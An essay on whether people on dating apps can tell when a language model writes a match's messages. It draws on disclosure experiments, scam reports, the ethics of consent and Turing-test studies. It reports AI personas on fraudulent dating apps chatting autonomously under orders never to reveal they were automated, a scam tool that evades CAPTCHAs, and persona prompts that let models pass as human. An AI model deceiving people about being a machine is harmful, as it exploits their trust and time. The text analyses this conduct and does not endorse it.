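# Whether dating matches can tell they are chatting with a language model

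## What a match sees, and what there is to find out

Dating apps such as Tinder, Hinge and Bumble open a private text chat between two people once each has approved the other's profile. They usually write to each other for some days before they speak or meet, and during that time most of what they know about each other comes from their messages.

In an ordinary case, two people match on a dating app and chat for a week. She writes her own messages, and he copies each one into ChatGPT, asks for a reply and pastes the result into the app, occasionally changing a word. By the end of the week they have traded perhaps a hundred messages and chosen a bar to meet at. He has not mentioned the chatbot, and the app does not label his messages.

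Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, which produce text by predicting likely continuations of the text they have received. Here, the *user* is a dater who has a model write, or help write, his side of a chat, and the *match* is the person he is chatting with. The question is whether she can tell. The practice is common enough that the press has a word for it, chatfishing. Scientific American's *So You Fell for a Robot* distinguishes it from catfishing, the older trick of using an entirely fake identity.

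### How much of the chat a model can write

Pasting every reply is one way to use a model, and the ways differ on two scales. *Intersubjective Model of AI-mediated Communication* (2025), a paper on chat systems that alter messages between two people, takes both scales from earlier research. *Magnitude* is how much the AI changes a message, and *autonomy* is how far it works without the sender's supervision. In the example, the man's use of the model is high on magnitude because it wrote nearly all his words, and low on autonomy because nothing goes out until he sends it.

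The lightest common use of AI is help with an opening line. *AI chatbots hit the dating scene, becoming the lovelorn's modern-day Cyrano* (Associated Press, in ABC News, 2026) describes Marie Lansley, a 36-year-old in San Francisco who asks chatbots for help because she finds it hard to start conversations on the apps, though not in person. Hinge has its own AI conversation starters, so users can get suggestions without leaving the app. Mason Naung, a 25-year-old student, told the same reporter that he could see the use of AI for icebreakers, but that AI-written messages after those first exchanges would be a "small red flag".

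Someone who uses a model to polish a draft already has something to say and wants it worded better. Constructor University's *Love at first prompt* describes a study in which Lennart Ante interviewed 23 daters who wrote with AI and 22 who suspected or had confirmed that a match did. One dater who wrote with AI called herself "great in person but terrible at texting" and treated the model as a translator for thoughts she already had, according to Blockchain Research Lab's *New Research on the Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2026). Another was not a native English speaker and wanted matches to judge personality rather than phrasing.

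In *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text*, Wang and Luppi (2026) argue that a model is still an instrument when it fixes spelling or offers synonyms, but becomes a third party to the conversation once it interprets the other person, assesses the situation and suggests what to say. They call this a covert triad, in which the conversation still looks to one side like it is between two people. They developed the idea from 131 public posts, videos and articles, which they found with search terms that favour hidden and contested use, so their work doesn't show how often covert triads occur.

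Wingman apps save the user some copying and pasting. The user uploads a screenshot of the match's message to Rizz, Winggg or YourMove AI and gets suggested replies. YourMove AI advertises that it "puts your texting on cruise control", as Scientific American notes, but the user still has to send the messages. Opening lines, polished drafts and pasted replies are all *AI-assisted messages* as long as a person reads, chooses and sends them.

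In an *automated chat*, a model writes and sends the replies without the user reading each one. Leshchikova, Zaytsev and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation Asymmetry in Agentic Recommender Systems*, call this the step from assistance to delegation. They surveyed 2,617 users of the dating platform Fledge.Love using mock-ups of an agent that messages the user's matches, with settings for its tone and for whether it starts conversations or only replies. Of the respondents, 40.7% rated sending such an agent above hearing from one, while 2.1% rated them the other way round, which hints at why a match might want to know whether they are chatting with one. Volar, a real app that launched in late 2023 and closed the next year, let people train an AI version of themselves to flirt with someone else's. Its users knew they would be chatting with AI, but a user can also, in principle, run such an agent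 on an ordinary app without telling matches.

Some accounts have no honest dater behind them. The Record's *From AI with love* describes an early example, LoveGPT, which the security firm Avast found. The tool sets up fake profiles, tries to get past CAPTCHAs and phone checks, reads the inbox and responds to messages. It uses ChatGPT for profile descriptions and other text.

### Account, authorship, presence

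A match who wonders whether "this is real" could be asking at least three things: whether the account belongs to a real person, the one in the photos; whether that person wrote the messages; and whether that person is present in the chat. *Human presence* here means that a real person reads what the match sends and decides what goes back. People often treat these three questions as one, and a yes to any of them tends to reassure people about the others, even though it shouldn't.

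The answers about presence and authorship differ most easily when a real person is present but did not write the words. Breeanna Dobson, a 27-year-old whose story appears in El Financiero's *Hombres usan IA para coquetear* (2026), told a man on Hinge that he sounded like a chatbot. He admitted to using Claude and took offence at the idea that he needed help to flirt with her. He had read her message and answered it, so only the authorship of his messages was in doubt.

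Suppose a user of the Fledge.Love design switches on the agent and goes to bed. The match writes at midnight and gets a warm answer. The account and photos are genuine, but the user did not write the answer and does not know about it until morning.

In romance-baiting scams, workers build trust with a victim over weeks of text before senior staff steer the victim towards a fraudulent cryptocurrency investment. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 insiders, many of them survivors of trafficking. One described playing a successful woman in her thirties who worked in the beauty industry; another said that the workers had scripted dialogues and "just had to copy and paste". Language models are now widely used in scam compounds, but the scheme never depended on them. A human worker who read every message could truthfully answer no to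 "are you a bot?", and the victim would be no safer.

A single operation can combine automated personas, real people and AI-suggested replies. In September 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reported on a China-based studio that ran more than 20 dating app variants, mainly for users in the United States, and advertised them as fully human. About 75% of the profiles were Claude personas and 25% were real people, according to CNA's *‘They did actually feel real’*. The personas chatted autonomously, under instructions never to reveal that they were automated. The real people were gig workers who took the live video calls, and a second model offered them three replies to choose from for some of their text messages. A customer who saw one of these workers on video had good evidence that the person existed but little evidence of who was writing the messages. On ordinary apps, too, a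 facial check such as Tinder's Face Check would not establish who writes the messages, as Digital Trends' *Looking for love* points out.

The gig workers also show that the person may not mean what they write, a problem that predates language models and that none of the three questions covers. Somebody can be real, present and the author of every word and still have no interest in a date.

Presence is a matter of degree. A user who reads the match's message, rejects two suggestions and sends a third is clearly present. A user who pastes each answer without reading it is hardly present on the definition above, even though he sends every message himself. The match cannot see the difference. The same model with the same instructions may produce the same sentence whether the user considers it, pastes it unread or is asleep, so inspecting the sentence can at best help show who wrote it, and evidence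 of presence has to come from elsewhere.

### What the match has to go on

A match has mostly the messages to go on, and they are short and informal. The line that made Dobson suspicious was a compliment about playlists. Daily Dot, covering a Reddit post with the same line, gives it as "You definitely give off 'makes a playlist for every life moment' energy." It is short, slangy and on topic. Many people online write that way, so The Next Web's *AI is writing your date's messages* seems to go too far in calling it a construction that no human would naturally produce. Dobson's suspicion turned out to be right, but the sentence alone could not have shown it. Other AI messages raise no suspicion. In CNN's *AI enters the chaotic world of online dating*, Franky Vergara, a 23-year-old in San Diego, says he told his cousin to ask ChatGPT how to answer a flirtatious Hinge message, and he thought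 the text she sent had no "AI vibe". He knew where it came from, though, so his opinion doesn't show what the recipient noticed.

A match can learn more from a week of chat than from one message, because she can compare messages. Once Dobson had named the problem, her match's messages lost their polish. Timing is another clue. Some of the recipients Ante interviewed mentioned unnaturally fast replies. But copying and pasting by hand may take as long as typing, and a developer can slow down an automated chat. Gressel and colleagues configured the agent in their experiment to mimic human texting patterns.

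The profile and photos are of limited help, because a user can have AI produce those too. VICE's *'Chatfishing' Is Becoming a Thing on Dating Apps* retells the story of a man whose page was full of photos from Mykonos, where he had never been. He told his date that he had made them with AI and that it was still his face. A user can also put a match's profile into his prompts, so knowing her interests well is no longer a fair sign that he has paid attention. Jackie, a 38-year-old in San Diego, spoke to a man who delivered long, oddly specific monologues on niche subjects that she had mentioned only in her profile.

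Jackie spoke to him by phone, and it sounded to her as though he had prepared the conversation with AI. A call is therefore better evidence that a person is there than that the person came up with the words. Even the face on a video call may mislead, since scam compounds sometimes use deepfake tools or brief stand-ins. Gulf News' *4,700 fake AI dating profiles talked to 25,000 people* reports that the apps Anthropic investigated could play a prerecorded "video" when no worker was free.

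She can learn far more by meeting in person. She can see whether the account's owner exists and compare the person with the texts. The users Ante interviewed dreaded this, and one likened it to cramming for an exam about a fake version of himself. But the meeting comes after the week of chat in which she wanted to know, and a dull evening proves little about who wrote the messages, since many people are funnier in writing than in person.

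### Counting right and wrong guesses

Whatever clues she uses, a match can fail to notice a chatbot, or she can suspect a person who simply writes well. The small example that follows uses invented numbers to count these two errors separately.

Suppose a model wrote one side of 20 chats out of 100. The *base rate*, the share of chats that are AI-written, is then 20%. A judge reads all 100 and flags the ones she thinks are AI-written. She catches 16 of the 20, so her *sensitivity* is 80%. She also flags 8 of the 80 chats that humans wrote, so her *false positive rate* is 10%. Of the 24 chats she flags, 8 were written by humans, so one in three of her flags is wrong.

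If the judge is just as good but only 10 in 100 chats are with a language model, she catches 8 of the 10 and wrongly flags 9 of the other 90. Most of her accusations, 9 of 17, are now false because there are fewer model chats to find. She is right about 89 chats overall, while somebody who assumed every chat was with a human would be right about 90. An accuracy figure alone is therefore little help to a match deciding whether to believe her own suspicion.

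If instead three chats in four were automated, as the mix of profiles on the apps in Anthropic's report might suggest, about 96% of the same judge's flags would be correct. The share of correct flags therefore depends heavily on the base rate, which nobody seems to know for ordinary apps. The press repeats a figure of 26% of US singles, from a survey by Match and the Kinsey Institute. That figure counts people rather than chats, and it includes help with choosing photos and writing bios as well as messages.

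Sensitivity varies, as the base rate does. Whether people can tell depends on the model, the instructions the user gave it, how suspicious the match already is and how long the two have been chatting. It also depends on which chats count as "AI-written". If one borrowed opening line is enough, the base rate goes up and sensitivity very likely goes down, since in most of those chats the match would have only one sentence to notice.

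## Why it matters to the match: disclosure experiments and arguments

Psychologists have partly tested whether a match loses anything when a model writes the messages she enjoys. They give readers the same text and vary only what they say about its author. When two groups rate the text differently, the difference must come from what they believe about who wrote it.

### The same words under two labels

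In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) asked people to describe a complicated situation in their lives. Each person received a reply of similar length from either another participant or Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot at the time. The researchers labeled each reply as coming from a person or from Bing Chat, sometimes falsely. Replies written by the AI made people feel more heard than replies written by a person, but people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from the AI.

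The label lowered some ratings more than others. A Korean course page, *논문 복기를 통한 통계 분석 연습*, reanalyses the data from 455 recipients. The label explains about 8% of the variation in how connected people felt to the responder and 6% in how heard they felt, but little more than 1% in how accurate they found the reply. So people who thought they were reading a chatbot found its reply nearly as accurate as others did, but felt less connected to it. The effects are modest, but connection is closer than accuracy to what a match is looking for.

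The AI's better wording roughly offset the negative effect of its label. Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) point out in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* that people who knew they had an AI reply felt about as heard as people who knew they had a human one. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, which compared ChatGPT's answers with physicians' answers on an online forum, found the same two effects. Readers rated ChatGPT's answers as more empathetic, and they also gave higher empathy ratings to any answer they believed a physician had written. The highest ratings went to ChatGPT's answers when readers thought a physician had written them.

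*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) studied an exchange closer to two people getting to know each other than a single reply to a personal problem. Participants took turns with a partner answering eight personal questions, such as what their most treasured memory was. The partner's answers were prepared in advance, some by students in a laboratory and some by PaLM 2, a Google language model, which answered as invented students. A virtual waiting room and random delays made the exchange look live.

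Afterwards, each participant chose one of nine pictures of two circles, from barely to almost fully overlapping, to show how close they felt to their partner. Among 334 students, the average rating was 4.17 for those who believed their partner was human and 3.72 for those who believed it was an AI, a gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation. Those who expected an AI also wrote less, about 182 words in total compared with 198. Closeness still rose over the conversation in both groups. Everyone was paired with someone of their own gender, and the researchers recruited only heterosexual students because they were studying friendship, so the gap may well differ in size in dating.

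When participants believed the partner was human, they felt closer to the AI's characters than to the real students (4.48 against 3.85). The AI's answers contained more self-disclosure, which probably helped. The paper's full title says that AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human", but the label's effect on the AI's advantage was not statistically significant, so the evidence for "only" is weaker than the title suggests.

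### A dating experiment that found no difference

Szczuka, Mühl and colleagues (2025), in *10 Questions to Fall in Love with ChatGPT*, ran a similar comparison in a dating setting. They told German and Canadian participants that the study was testing a new matchmaking algorithm. Participants answered ten personal questions, were told that their match was a human or an AI, and read the match's answers. Both groups read the same answers, all written by ChatGPT. Among the 307 people in the analysis, the label made no significant difference to closeness or to interest in love, friendship, sex or other intimacy with the match.

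This is the experiment closest to the subject, but there are reasons to give less weight to its apparent finding that daters don't mind. The researchers removed 192 of the 543 people they had recruited because they misidentified what their match was, and ended up with fewer than the 347 participants they had planned for. They also adjusted the comparison for how much participants liked the answers. Participants found the same answers less natural and lifelike under the AI label, and among those with an AI match, people who found the answers more natural and lifelike liked them more. If the label reduces closeness by making the answers less likeable, adjusting for liking removes some of the effect the experiment was meant to measure.

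The adjustment probably isn't hiding a large effect, though, since the unadjusted averages favoured the human match only slightly. A better reason for caution is that participants read one set of answers from a match they had no prospect of meeting. Unlike someone on a real app who finds out on day seven, they hadn't spent a week writing to anybody, and as far as they knew, nobody had deceived them about the AI.

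### When a real person stands behind AI-written text

In all of these experiments, an AI label meant that no person had answered. A dater who pastes replies from ChatGPT is a real person using words he didn't write. Jakesch, French and colleagues (2019) tested a situation closer to this in *AI-Mediated Communication*. They showed people profiles of Airbnb hosts and asked how much they trusted the host. Humans had written every profile, but the researchers told some participants that an AI system had composed the text from a few details the host had entered.

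In the first experiment, one group believed that AI had written all ten profiles and the other believed that the hosts had. Both groups gave an average trust rating of 66.64 out of 100. In the second, new participants were told that they would see a mix of AI-written and host-written profiles, and they trusted hosts less when they suspected AI. A third experiment used a different set of profiles and labeled some of them. Hosts whose profiles had an AI label were rated about 4 points lower than the other hosts. In a group that had to guess, hosts whose profiles seemed "definitely" human averaged 78, compared with 62 for those whose profiles seemed "definitely" AI-generated. Part of this wider gap may exist because readers who already dislike a host are quicker to suspect AI.

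Dating apps are mixed in this sense because only some people write their own messages, so using a model reveals something about the person who chose to. Several participants resented the hosts they suspected of using AI. One thought AI profiles were a bit lazy, "which makes me question what else they'll be lazy about." Others thought the profiles lacked emotion or authenticity, though real hosts had written all of them.

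### Whether a deceived match loses anything

Together, the experiments make it fairly likely that people value a conversation partly because they believe a person is there. When Yin et al. and Kleinert et al. compared AI and human words under the same label, the AI's words did as well as the human ones or better, so the experiments don't show that AI's words are worse.

The experiments also don't show that a match who never finds out feels worse. People who mistook AI text for a human's tended to give the highest ratings. If how the chat feels were all that mattered, the user would benefit his match by using a model without disclosing it.

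That conclusion is hard to accept, because a match wants more than the feeling that someone likes her. A woman might write long letters to an old friend who stopped reading them years ago and has an assistant answer. The woman may be happy with the friendship, but she is mistaken about something she cares about, and she would want to know. The experiments can't settle whether that mistake is a harm in itself, but they do make it harder to claim that nobody cares who wrote the messages.

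A match's objection to AI-written replies seems to be more than prejudice. When she learns that a model wrote them, she learns something real about whether the man she likes has paid her any attention. That seems to make her unlike a taster who mistakenly marks down the same wine when it comes from a cheaper bottle. A sceptic could still say that readers of labelled messages are making the taster's mistake. Kleinert and colleagues call the label effect an "anti-AI bias", and Ovsyannikova and colleagues suggest that attitudes to empathetic AI can improve as people get used to it. But people may also prefer a human without being wrong about quality, as *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* found.

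### Arguments for a claim to know

In a 2023 essay for The Atlantic, "The Problem With Counterfeit People", the philosopher Daniel Dennett compared AI systems that pass as human with counterfeit money and wanted the law to punish both making them and passing them on. A forged note harms the person who accepts it and makes everyone else warier of real notes. The Airbnb experiments fit that second effect, since readers trusted genuine hosts less once they knew that some profiles might be artificial.

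The Claude personas on the apps that Anthropic investigated are counterfeit people in Dennett's sense. A real man who pastes in a chatbot's replies is not a counterfeit person, so if his match has a claim to know about the chatbot, it must be for other reasons.

One argument concerns consent. She agreed to a private conversation with the person in the photos, not to Wang and Luppi's covert triad, in which a model is the third party. Whenever he pastes her messages into a chatbot, he also sends them to the company that runs it without her agreement. He might say that everyone on the apps knows this happens by now and accepts it. The lopsided answers in the Fledge.Love survey give some reason to doubt that. People would much rather do this to others than have it done to them, which makes it difficult to infer that they tacitly consent to it.

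Consent can't require a man to tell his match everything. She doesn't know how many other people he is writing to, or whether he has used the same joke on all of them, and few would say he has to tell her. Whoever makes the consent argument has to explain why using a model is different. That is easy enough for automated chat, because the conversation she agreed to isn't taking place. The difference is less clear when he reads everything she writes and gets help with his answers.

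She also gives up time and intimacy. Participants in Kleinert and colleagues' experiment wrote only about 17 more words over the whole exchange when they believed a human would read them. In a real chat the match can lose much more time, because she could have spent the week talking to somebody else. People also tend to confide in those who confide in them, and the participants revealed more about themselves when their partner's answers revealed more. If a model invents a painful memory and she answers with a real one, only she has taken a risk by sharing it.

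The remaining argument treats messages as evidence about the sender. Researchers who study online communication distinguish signals by how hard they are to fake. In an example from Jakesch and colleagues, a Cornell email address is harder to fake than a claim to attend Cornell. A week of funny, attentive messages used to be fairly hard to fake, because the sender, or a friend writing for them, had to be funny and attentive.

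Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the men on an app are funny in person, and that without help 80% of them and 20% of the others can keep up a funny week of messages. Men who are funny in person then account for 80% of the funny chats. If models let 60% of the others keep up a funny week, that share falls to 57%. The funny men's messages are now weaker evidence that they are funny in person, even though those men have changed nothing. A match therefore has a reason to care about models even when the man she is chatting with doesn't use one.

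Daters expect some polish. Jakesch and colleagues describe a theory that treats a dating profile as a promise, which allows small misrepresentations but not significant ones. Using a language model to write an opening line is probably allowed, but using one to write a week of witty messages looks more like making a promise the sender can't keep in person.

### The friend who helps, and people who need help

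What bothers a match is how much of the conversation someone else has written. People have always asked friends what to text back, and hardly anyone thinks a match has a right to know. Asking ChatGPT for an occasional message is comparable. But if a friend wrote every reply for a week and the match found out, she would probably object to that too. Friends usually get bored or have work to do before it goes that far, so a language model matters mainly because it makes writing every reply so easy.

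Users who struggle with text have a more serious objection. The woman in Ante's interviews who called herself terrible at texting had a point, because her own messages would have misled a match about what she was like, and messages written with a model may have been more accurate. The same goes for someone writing in a second language, whose clumsy phrasing doesn't show how funny he is in his first language. A neurodivergent dater may know what he wants to say but be unsure how it will sound. For some disabled users, typing a hundred messages may be painful or exhausting.

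A duty to disclose would burden these people more than others. They might have to reveal a disability to a stranger to explain why they use a model, and they would have to rely on the match to understand what the admission meant. In experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain, Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, found that an AI label made news headlines seem less accurate, even when the headlines were true and a human had written them. They attribute this to readers assuming that AI had done everything. If a match makes the same assumption, she may take "I use AI for my messages" to mean that the sender hasn't been reading hers.

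Keeping quiet doesn't fully protect them either. In the Airbnb experiments, readers took a colloquial style and personal details as signs of human writing, and bullet-style lists of facts as signs of AI. Readers could easily mistake a careful writer's textbook English for AI, even if the writer never used a model.

### Help with words, or nobody there

One response is that a user must tell his match about the language model only if he isn't present in the chat himself. As long as he is present, he may get help with his words without saying so.

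This handles the difficult cases well. The second-language writer, the woman who can't text and the man who asks a friend are all present, so they don't have to explain themselves. The user who switches on an agent and goes to bed is not present, however good the agent is or however faithfully it imitates him. A disabled user who hands the chat over entirely would have to disclose it, which is a real burden, but he would only have to say that an agent is answering, not why.

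The line also fits the arguments from consent and from time. If he reads her messages and chooses his answers, she is having the conversation she agreed to, and somebody is receiving what she confides. But she still learns little about what he is like. A man can read every message attentively, choose the funniest of three suggested replies each time, and have nothing to say when they meet.

Readers in experiments don't seem to make this distinction. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* compared advice labelled "human", "AI" or "human + AI", with around 350 people rating each. They found advice with either AI label less empathetic and less reliable than the "human" advice, by about the same amount. *People choose to receive human empathy* describes another experiment, in which readers saw AI-written replies, some of them presented as human. The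 more readers suspected that AI had edited the supposedly human replies, the less empathetic they found them.

The medical result may not apply to dating, because patients and matches want different things. Patients may take AI involvement to mean the doctor was in a hurry, whereas a match who is told "my English is bad, so I have it corrected" has an innocent explanation. Even so, it would be unwise to promise a user that his match will forgive him because he read her messages.

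Daters also don't all agree on where help becomes objectionable. Mason Naung, who drew his line just after the icebreakers, was judging by the stage of the conversation. That makes some sense, since an opener requires little from the match and she has not yet told him anything. A farewell after one dull date is a similar case because there won't be a next meeting for it to mislead her about, although she may still feel that he owed her a sentence of his own. Words he didn't write can mislead her most between those points, when she is deciding whether to trust him.

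The presence line also leaves out Breeanna Dobson's objection, which was that the flirting wasn't her match's own. He was present, so on this view he didn't have to tell her he was using Claude. Perhaps he did nothing wrong by staying silent, but once she told him he sounded like a chatbot, denying that he was using Claude would have been a lie about something she had shown she cared about. A match has a stronger claim to an honest answer than to being told unprompted, and she is owed that answer even when the model has only helped with the words.

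## Turing tests: what judges who are looking for a machine can detect

A match who asks whether a chatbot is writing may not get an honest answer, and then she has to judge from the chat itself. Turing tests show how well people do this when they know they may be chatting with a machine and their only task is to find out. The judges were students, paid participants and online game players, not daters.

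The mathematician Alan Turing proposed the game in 1950 to replace the question of whether machines can think. Philosophers still argue about whether a machine that passes is intelligent, but a match only needs to know whether people can tell the machine from a human.

### One partner or two

In a *two-party* test, a judge chats by text with one partner, who may be a human or a machine, and says which it was. In a *three-party* test, which is closer to Turing's original game, the judge chats with a human and a machine at the same time and picks the human.

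Jones and Bergen (2026) explain in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* why a three-party test should be harder for the machine than a two-party test. The judge can compare the machine with a real person instead of with her idea of one, and she knows that exactly one of her partners is a machine. A trusting judge who calls everybody human would pass every machine in a two-party test, but in a three-party test she has to identify one partner as the machine.

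The two designs also count mistakes differently. A two-party test separately measures how often judges detect the machine (sensitivity) and how often they mistake a human for one (the false positive rate). In a three-party test, a judge who mistakes the machine for the human also mistakes the human for the machine, so researchers report only the machine's *win rate*, the share of games in which the judge picked it as the human. Random guessing would produce a win rate of 50%.

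Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, ran one-window and two-window tests with the same small language model, Llama 3.2 1B. When the model had instructions to act human, 18 of 41 judges (44%) recognised it as a machine in a single chat window. With a human in a second window, 22 of 31 judges (71%) told the two apart. Without those instructions, accuracy was 68% with one window and 93% with two. The judges with two windows also had five minutes instead of two and earned a bonus for a right answer, so the second window may explain only part of the difference.

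### Early tests with one partner

The largest Turing test so far was an online game by AI21 Labs that more than 1.5 million people played in its first month. The game paired each player with another player or a bot for two minutes, long enough for each side to send four or five short messages (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, *Human or Not?*, 2023). Players guessed right in 68% of games. They recognised 60% of the bots (the sensitivity) and mistook 27% of the humans for bots (the false positive rate).

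Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen then tested GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, in five-minute games. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), players took GPT-4 for a human in 49.7% of games with the best prompt tested, and took real people for humans in 66%. Their more controlled test, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), recruited 500 people who each played once. Judges took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time, real people 67% of the time, and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, 22% of the time. Researchers include ELIZA to check that judges can spot at least a crude machine.

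These judges called GPT-4 a machine in 46% of games and called a real person a machine in 33%. At those rates, in the earlier example of 100 chats, 20 of them with a language model, they would catch about 9 of the 20 and wrongly accuse about 26 of the 80 humans. About a quarter of their accusations would be right, compared with a fifth if they accused people at random. The judges were more confident than this accuracy warrants, averaging 73% confidence when they decided that GPT-4 was human.

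Judges did worse in a follow-up with a newer model, GPT-4o, which they mistook for a human in about three games out of four.

### The three-party test

The best-known result comes from a three-party test reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), a preprint. The journal PNAS published a fuller version in May 2026. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website for recruiting paid study participants. Everyone played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human partner.

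The judge saw two chats side by side on a screen that looked like a messaging app. She had five minutes, and then she said which partner was human, how confident she was and why. The researchers analysed 1,023 games. A typical chat contained about eight messages.

The language models received one of two prompts. The shorter one stated that the model was about to take part in a Turing test and that its goal was to convince the judge that it was human. It also included the game's rules, recent news and other facts that a human participant would know. To all of this, the *persona prompt* added instructions to act as a young, introverted person who was familiar with internet culture and used slang.

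| Machine | Win rate with undergraduates | Win rate with Prolific participants | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona prompt | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

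When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was given the persona prompt, judges picked it as the human over the real person in almost three out of four games. They also could not reliably tell Meta's LLaMa-3.1 from a person. Judges picked ELIZA at low rates, which shows that they weren't all choosing at random.

The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate. Without it, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA, a program some sixty years older. GPT-4.5 could evidently write like a convincing young person, but it didn't when the prompt only asked it to seem human. A match's chances of detecting the model therefore depend partly on how carefully the user prompts it. A man who pastes in her message and asks for "a good reply" will probably get something closer to the model's usual style than a man who has described how he wants to sound.

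The undergraduates were better judges than the Prolific participants. Jones and Bergen suggest this was because they could draw on knowledge they shared with the human partner, such as the latest slang or where to have lunch on campus. But they still picked GPT-4.5 over a fellow student as the human in 69% of games.

### Whether more time helps

Five minutes is very little compared with a week on a dating app. Jones and Bergen therefore ran the test again with 205 new Prolific participants and fifteen-minute games. The typical chat now had 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the rerun used GPT-5 with the same persona prompt. GPT-5 won 89 of 150 games (59%), which is only just distinguishable from chance. LLaMa-3.1 won 56% and ELIZA 17%.

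GPT-5's 59% win rate in the fifteen-minute test is well below GPT-4.5's 76% in the five-minute test with the same kind of participants, but both the model and the time limit had changed. LLaMa-3.1 allows a better comparison because it was in both tests. Its win rate among Prolific participants fell from 65% to 56% with the longer limit, though with about 150 games in each test, that drop could be due to chance. In the five-minute tests, judges did better against LLaMa-3.1 in games that lasted longer, but in the fifteen-minute test, exchanging more messages didn't make judges more accurate. Some extra time may help a little, but ten more minutes did not enable these judges to pick out the human.

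*A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2026; first version 2025) reported a very different result. The team tried to follow Turing's instructions as closely as possible and set no time limit. Judges at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand sat in front of two laptops and, when they had decided, labelled one "HUMAN" and the other "COMPUTER". Of the 37 judges, 36 correctly identified the model, GPT-4-Turbo. Half of the judges took more than about twelve minutes.

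Temtsin and colleagues suggest that short time limits may explain why machines passed in other tests, but their own data offer little support for this. They found no link between how long a game lasted and whether the judge was right, though with only a single wrong verdict against the computer, they could hardly have found one. Their judges also didn't take much longer than the fifteen minutes in which GPT-5 and LLaMa-3.1 passed.

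The prompt is a more likely explanation. It instructed GPT-4-Turbo to pose as a student at the university and make frequent grammatical errors, but also to answer "in formal language", which is an odd way for a student to chat. It also included an instruction to wait before answering, which a model can't follow on its own. Unless the software added a delay, judges may have identified the model by the speed of its replies.

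GPT-4-Turbo was also an older model than GPT-4.5. Judges in the five-minute test correctly identified the related GPT-4o 79% of the time when it had no persona prompt, so it isn't surprising that judges scored well against a model of that generation. In a small WhatsApp test by Rahimov and colleagues, judges also recognised ChatGPT-4 in nine games out of ten, after about seven minutes.

Of the three explanations, the prompt has the best evidence, because changing only the prompt raised the share of judges who took GPT-4.5 for a human from 36% to 73%. The model probably matters as well. The evidence for time is the weakest, although GPT-4-Turbo's failure shows that judges can be very accurate when the machine has been given poor instructions.

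A Finnish test combined a newer model, a persona prompt and no time limit. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail because models have much less Finnish than English to learn from, and everyday Finnish differs a good deal from the written language. Each judge sent questions to a human and to the model and saw both answers together. The researchers described the experiment to the model and asked it to suggest a persona prompt. The prompt described a Finn aged 18 to 35 who writes quickly on a phone, leaves some sentences unfinished, is sometimes evasive and doesn't keep offering friendly validation.

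Of the 36 final verdicts, 17 (47%) were correct, 16 were wrong, and three were counted as undecided because the judges had marked themselves as uncertain. This is about what guessing would produce, but with only 36 games, the result is also consistent with judges being right anywhere from about a third to over three-fifths of the time. The model also had some help, because it was prompted to match the length of the human's answer. A model on a dating app wouldn't have that information.

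The Finnish games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, but each judge typically asked only about five questions. The test is therefore weak evidence about what a judge could learn from a hundred messages.

### How a machine can seem more human than a person

A win rate of 73% seems impossible if the best a machine can do is to be exactly like a human, because judges should then pick it at most half the time. Rahimov and colleagues argue on similar grounds that when judges do worse than chance, the experiment is flawed.

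Judges don't know how humans and machines actually write, so they compare each partner with their own expectations. Suppose a judge thinks machines write carefully and people write sloppily. One partner is a real woman who uses full stops and answers every question in turn, and the other is a model told to use slang. The judge will pick the model as the human, and so will most judges who share her expectations. Judges can therefore choose a model over many actual people if its prompt fits the common idea of a young person chatting online. One Prolific participant explained her verdict by saying that A, which was GPT-4.5, "had human vibes" while B "had human imitation vibes".

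If both contestants were human, judges would often pick one of them as the human more than half the time because of personality or manner. Jones and Bergen suggest that the human partners might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they had been told to play an introverted nineteen-year-old who uses slang.

A 73% win rate also means that the judges weren't simply guessing. The chats contained some evidence of who wrote them, but the judges misread it and tended to pick the machine as the human. If they had reversed every verdict, they would have been right 73% of the time.

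Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, looked for this kind of unused evidence in an experiment without chat. More than 3,800 people read short stories about misunderstandings, irony and deception. They then saw two written answers to a question about each story, one by a person and one by a GPT model, and had to pick out either the human's answer or the machine's. On a measure of how well people told the two apart, where zero means guessing, the score for finding the human's answer fell from 1.10 with GPT-4 to 0.27 with GPT-5. The score for finding the machine's answer fell from 1.36 to 0.77.

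GPT-5's answers had become more like people's, but a simple statistical model that looked at features such as typos, punctuation and repetition could still identify the human answer about 92% of the time, compared with 98% for GPT-4. Human readers made only modest use of these clues, and they may not be able to learn to use them as the statistical model did. The researchers built that model from answers they already knew to be human or machine-written, all responding to the same kind of question. A dating match has no such set of known examples, and the messages in a chat don't all answer one kind of question.

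### What judges asked and what misled them

Most judges in the three-party test chatted much as people do on dating apps. They made small talk in 61% of games, asking about the partner's day or job, and in half of the games they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. In 19% of games, they asked directly whether the partner was human. Only 12% of games included the kind of knowledge or reasoning questions that Turing imagined.

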